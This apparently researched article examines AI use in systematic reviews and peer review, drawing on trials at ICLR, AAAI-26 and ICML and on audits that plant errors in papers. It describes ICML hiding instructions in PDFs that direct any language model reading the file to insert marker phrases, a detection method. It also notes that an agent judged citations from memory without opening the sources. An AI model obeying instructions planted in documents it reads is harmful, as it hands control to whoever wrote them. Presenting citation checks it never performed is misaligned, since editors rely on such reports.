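Cochrane's standards make independent extraction by two people mandatory for outcome data, such as hazard ratios, and highly desirable for study characteristics. A person who verifies an AI's draft is not extracting the data independently, even if the draft is very good. So a team that wants to use AI this way has to justify a change to the normal method.

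The joint statement by Flemyng and colleagues calls for human oversight but doesn't specify how much checking each task needs. In March 2026, the Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis initiative (RAISE) released more specific guidance, with recommendations for each combination of review task and type of tool. Cochrane explains that if a use is "acceptable", reviewers may put the AI's output directly into the review, provided they acknowledge and account for any limitations or biases. Other uses require human verification.

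For an acceptable use of AI, Cochrane asks authors to disclose the AI and briefly justify it. Where human verification is required, they must also describe how they verified the output. This description is useful because "a reviewer verified the data" could mean that someone compared every number with its table or that someone clicked "confirm" without checking. If a tool is promising but the evidence for it has gaps, a team may still use it with additional verification or validation. In every case, Cochrane expects authors to show that the tool won't compromise the rigor of their review.

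Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* interprets the guidance as requiring teams to validate AI screening within their own review and recommending that people check extracted data for invented and missing values. The company has a commercial interest in how reviewers interpret the rules, but its interpretation fits the evidence that a tool's accuracy on someone else's review does not reliably predict its accuracy on a new topic, and that omissions are among the most common extraction errors.

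Cochrane is also testing AI tools in its own reviews, starting with Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. The trade publication Knowledgespeak reports that the study will cover about 15 review updates. Cochrane has set expectations in advance for sensitivity, errors and usability, and can drop a tool that falls short or add a new one during the study. According to slides published by the National Academies, the study compares people alone, people with AI, and fully automated methods on the same kinds of task. It could therefore show whether human checking makes the AI's work more accurate, and whether the checked result is better than what people produce alone.

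## What happens when reviewers and editors work with AI?

If the misread 0.62 gets past the review team, the next people who could catch it are a journal's referees and editor. The referees criticize the paper and recommend a decision, and the editor decides. The big computer science conferences, which have run most of the trials of AI in peer review, divide the work further. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17,886 reviewers judged 24,661 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The 1,728 area chairs, with about 14 papers each, weighed the reviews and recommended decisions. Senior area chairs and program chairs made the final decisions.

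AI can enter this process in at least three places:

| What the AI does | Who sees it | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a reviewer's review | The reviewer and the program chairs | ICLR 2025 |
| Writes a separate review | Authors, reviewers and chairs | AAAI-26 |
| Summarizes the reviews and discussion | The area chair | Mock-ups, and chairs' own use of chatbots |

Only a separate review is likely to catch the 0.62, and only if the AI opens the original trial report. The system at ICLR wasn't supposed to raise new criticisms, and a summary can only repeat what some referee has noticed.

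### Comments on a reviewer's review

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) tested the first kind of help in October and November 2024, for its 2025 meeting. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe a system that makes five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

1. An hour after a reviewer submits a review, two calls separately read it with the paper. Each lists comments that are vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper. Neither call receives the reviewer's scores.
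2. A third call merges the two lists.
3. A fourth removes suggestions that are inaccurate, unclear or nitpicking.
4. A fifth pairs each remaining suggestion with the comment it concerns.

Four automatic tests then check that the feedback is constructive, addresses the reviewer, adds something to what the reviewer wrote and has the right format. If the feedback fails, the system starts again, and after a second failure it sends nothing. More than 96% of the feedback passed. But no test checks whether a suggestion is right about the paper. For that, the system relied on the fourth call and on a rule that the model must quote the paper before telling a reviewer they had misunderstood it. As a result, the model seldom told reviewers they had misunderstood the paper, and mostly asked them to be more specific.

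The organizers randomly chose about half of the reviews to receive feedback. Reviewers could ignore it, and the authors and area chairs never saw it.

| | Not chosen | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 22,364 | 22,467 |
| Reviewers who revised | 9.4% | 26.6% of the 18,946 who got feedback |
| Average words added | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

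(The last row compares papers where no review was chosen with papers where at least one was.)

The feedback clearly caused revisions. The 26.6% revision rate excludes reviews that the system classified as needing no feedback, so it isn't perfectly comparable with the control group's 9.4%. But even if nobody revised any of those reviews, the rate across all the chosen reviews would be 22%, 13 points above the control group's.

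Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Those 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the figure doesn't describe the average effect of getting feedback. The comparison was about clarity, specificity and usefulness to authors, and a specific criticism can still be wrong. In one example, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of open models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. The new question was more precise, but it replaced a request for results that were already in the paper with a request for results that weren't.

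The difference in acceptance was not significant. If the trial's three groups of papers were equal in size, as planned, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 points fewer acceptances to 3.3 points more.

### How reviewers received the comments

*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, February 2026) surveyed 51 of these reviewers and interviewed nine. Forty of the 51 (78.4%) said they had intended to revise, and 29 (56.9%) did. Their revision rate was more than twice the rate in the trial, so the people who answered were probably unusually interested in the tool, or remembered it because they had used it. They rated its feedback slightly above neutral for relevance (4.5 out of 7) and about neutral for constructiveness (3.9).

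Of the 19 who described their changes, nine added explanations or examples. One made "some language changes, but not my decisions". Among those who changed nothing, some found the suggestions redundant, one said the AI had misidentified what they were asking for in their review, and one suggested the reason might have been laziness.

More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their reviews. This could be underreliance, or their reviews may have needed less work. The survey doesn't show which, because nobody judged whether the suggestions they rejected were good. The correlation was also weak (−0.30) and could be due to chance, since it was the only significant one among the several background factors that Chen and colleagues tested.

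### A separate AI review for every paper

In the autumn of 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one AI review, labeled as such, to the two or more human reviews for each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The whole process took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. OpenAI, a conference sponsor, donated the credits that paid for it.

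The AI reviews contained no score and no recommendation, which is a sensible precaution against automation bias.

The organizers received 5,834 survey responses, but only 2,009 of these were about AI reviews. The others rated human reviews, for comparison. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average ratings differed as follows:

| Statement about the review | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
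| Identifies technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raises points not considered before | 0.61 better |
| Is thorough | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasizes minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Contains technical errors itself | 0.22 worse |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

People preferred the AI reviews, but the size of the preference is uncertain. Authors favored the AI more strongly than committee members did, and authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors may not be the best judges of how thorough the human reviewers were, since those reviewers had just criticized their papers. Everyone also knew which review the AI had written.

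Other comparisons of review quality have mixed results, though the most recent favors AI. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better on every measure they could construct, even against human reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They also cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Turner's reply, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026), accepts that AI can do a reviewer's job of improving a paper, but argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor with human reviewers they trust.

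A good review doesn't always lead to a good decision. In a survey at AAAI-26, 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. Nobody checked whether the changes were for the better. Only 12 responses about AI reviews came from area chairs, who are closest to the decision. Every paper got an AI review, so there is no comparison group to show what the committee would have decided without one.

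Biswas and colleagues tested the system on 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. It caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The stage devoted to errors about a paper's significance caught 53% of those errors, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%, so the system dropped some problems it had found when it wrote the reviews. The organizers kept logs of every stage, but a chair who reads only the finished review won't know to check them for dropped problems.

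### What area chairs asked for

Area chairs do the job in different ways, which makes it hard to design one tool for them. Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026), in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, interviewed 27 ICLR area chairs. Some read the papers, argued for the ones they found promising and tried to educate the reviewers. Others behaved more like judges, deferring to the reviewers' consensus and avoiding opinions of their own. Some spent about ten minutes on a paper and others several hours. Five worried about whether it was proper to overrule the reviewers at all.

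The study appeared in August 2026, but the interviews date from August and September 2023, when few of the chairs could have used a good AI summary. They were shown four mock-ups:

| Mock-up | What it displayed | What chairs asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Argument labels | The topic of each comment, and whether it was positive or negative | Leave the review in its original order, and let chairs and reviewers correct the labels |
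| Review scores | Ratings of each review's clarity, consistency and tone | Explain where the scores come from, and let chairs adjust them |
| Summary | Points of agreement and disagreement, in the reviewers' words | Make the chair edit it before using it, and let reviewers check it |
| Comments in context | Each comment beside the relevant passage and the authors' response | Flag unresolved arguments, and mark passages that several reviewers criticized |

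The last design would help most with the misread hazard ratio. If a referee had written that one trial's effect looked too large, the chair would see the comment next to the table it concerned. The chair would still need the original trial report to find the right row, but would know which report to open. Several chairs warned that the links could be wrong or leave out relevant text.

The chairs who asked for summaries that must be edited feared that they or their colleagues would get lazy and paste the AI's text into the decision. Nobody has tested whether forced editing prevents this. A chair could meet the requirement by changing one adjective. It might work better to make the chair write down which criticism decided the case and select the comment it came from. Bad summaries are riskiest for hands-off chairs, because someone who spends ten minutes on a paper is unlikely to discover what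 the summary left out.

Meanwhile, some area chairs have started using language models without specially designed tools. In a survey after ICML 2026, 75 of 160 area chairs said they had used a language model for their duties. Nearly half of those who described their use had used it to synthesize the reviews. The conference had given them no specific guidance.

Eighteen of the 27 chairs interviewed said that when reviewers disagreed, they relied on long, detailed reviews with concrete evidence. AI help made reviews longer at both ICLR and ICML. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which padding reviews with useless text raised evaluators' ratings of them. So AI could give a mistaken reviewer more influence over the decision just by helping them write more.

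### The choice of model

How many errors an AI review catches depends heavily on which model wrote it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors included wrong numbers, faulty equations, misreported citations and contradictions within the paper. Twelve AI systems then reviewed the papers. Six of these used a single call to one of three models, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions:

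| Share of planted errors caught | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |

With the short prompt, which is probably close to what a hurried reviewer would type, the best and worst models were about 50 points apart. Newer models have since replaced all three. They probably catch more and may rank differently, so a reviewer can't rely on this table to choose a model.

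For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems reported in the unaltered papers were clearly false. But 30% of the mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so a reviewer should work through those objections by hand before sending them to an author. Other language models judged most of the detections and false alarms, and a person checked the detections for only one paper.

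Using several AI systems together helps reviewers catch more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, which suggests that human reviewers could concentrate on finding what is missing. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would also add up when a reviewer combines several systems.

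People can have much lower detection rates than these. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

### One sentence in the prompt

In November 2026, Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim reported an experiment in which they gave four models one extra sentence saying that the manuscript had already been revised once. According to Torres's summary, the share of 200 published papers that the models would accept rose from 4% to 18%. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it rose from 15.5% to 68.5%.

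If each model reviewed every paper, nearly all of the overall increase came from Gemini, and the other three must have accepted fewer than 2% of papers on average even with the extra sentence. The finding is therefore as much about Gemini as about prompts in general.

It's also unclear which answer was wrong. All the papers had been published, so the higher acceptance rate was closer to what the journals decided. A human referee might reasonably be more lenient with a revised manuscript too. But that sentence doesn't affect whether a paper has a flaw, and a system that changes its recommendation on half of the papers because of that sentence is a poor basis for a decision.

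In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) also had four models review 200 published articles, possibly in the same experiment. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 100% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models detected between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 favors papers written in the style of native English speakers. It found no such preference with the standard prompt or three shorter versions, but a strong one when the prompt told the model to give weight to style. Leaving routine instructions out of a prompt may be harmless, but adding a fact or a priority can change the outcome.

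### Could a reviewer see either problem?

A reader can't tell from a review whether the model missed an error. If Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooks the wrong hazard ratio and GPT-5.5 catches it, the Gemini review doesn't mention the hazard ratio, but a review of a paper with the right number might not mention it either. The interface could at least name the model and version, and show what share of planted errors of each type the model catches.

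A record of tool calls would show more. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Code, an agent that could run scripts and download papers. With the short prompt on the astrophysics papers, it only read the manuscript and replied. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts, and the share of errors it caught rose from 29% to 61%. But it never opened a cited paper, although it had access to them. A reviewer who saw the log would know that the agent had judged the citations from memory. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, has to retrieve the cited papers, and it caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code. (CitePrism, the citation checker for editors, sees only the cited papers' abstracts.)

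The effect of a prompt is harder to notice, because the review's wording tends to change along with its score. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) examines what happens when extra guidance about scoring moves a model's score closer to a human one. When the score went up, the review usually also had more about strengths and less about weaknesses. An editor who reads such a favorable review will find reasons that fit the recommendation, and nothing to suggest that a different prompt would have produced the opposite. To find out, the editor would need to see the whole prompt, or have the software run the review again without the extra guidance and show where the two versions differ.

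Some reviewers submit AI-written text without noticing phrases that plainly don't belong. ICML hid instructions in the PDFs of papers whose reviewers were not allowed to use AI. The instructions directed any language model given the file to include two phrases, picked at random from about 170,000. Both phrases appeared in about 1.5% of some 53,000 reviews, or roughly 800. In the later survey, which excluded people caught this way, 84% of reviewers who had used a language model said they read and verified its output very or extremely carefully.

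### Are the final decisions more correct?

No trial has shown that AI help makes peer review decisions more or less correct. The trials that compared decisions with and without AI help measured how many papers were accepted, not whether the right ones were. Suppose a conference accepts 2,700 of 10,000 papers. If AI help led it to accept 300 flawed papers in place of 300 sound ones, its acceptance rate would still be 27%.

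The ICML trial, which ran from January to April 2026, is the most recent of these. Among papers whose authors were willing to allow some AI use, the organizers randomly moved 1,686 to a policy that banned it. The other 15,191 stayed under a policy that let reviewers use AI to understand the papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the papers. The acceptance rates were 27.0% with the ban and 26.5% without. The average scores were also practically the same, at 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6.

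The choice between these two policies therefore hardly affected outcomes. The results are weaker evidence about the effects of AI itself, because many reviewers ignored the rules. In the survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a use that it prohibited. The organizers also randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers and ran samples of their reviews through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It classified 52% of the reviews written under the ban as at least partly AI-written, compared with 65% under the looser policy. Because the two groups differed by only 13 percentage points, the trial would show only about an eighth of any effect that AI-written text had on scores. If the policy affected scores only through such text, and the detector is accurate, AI could shift a reviewer's score by up to about half a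 point without the trial detecting it.

Of the reviewers who used a language model, 76% said it had improved their reviews. But when area chairs rated reviews of the same paper written under the two policies, the average ratings were almost identical.

Even without AI, peer review has no reliable standard to measure against. Thakkar and colleagues note that when two NeurIPS committees independently judged the same papers in 2014, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.
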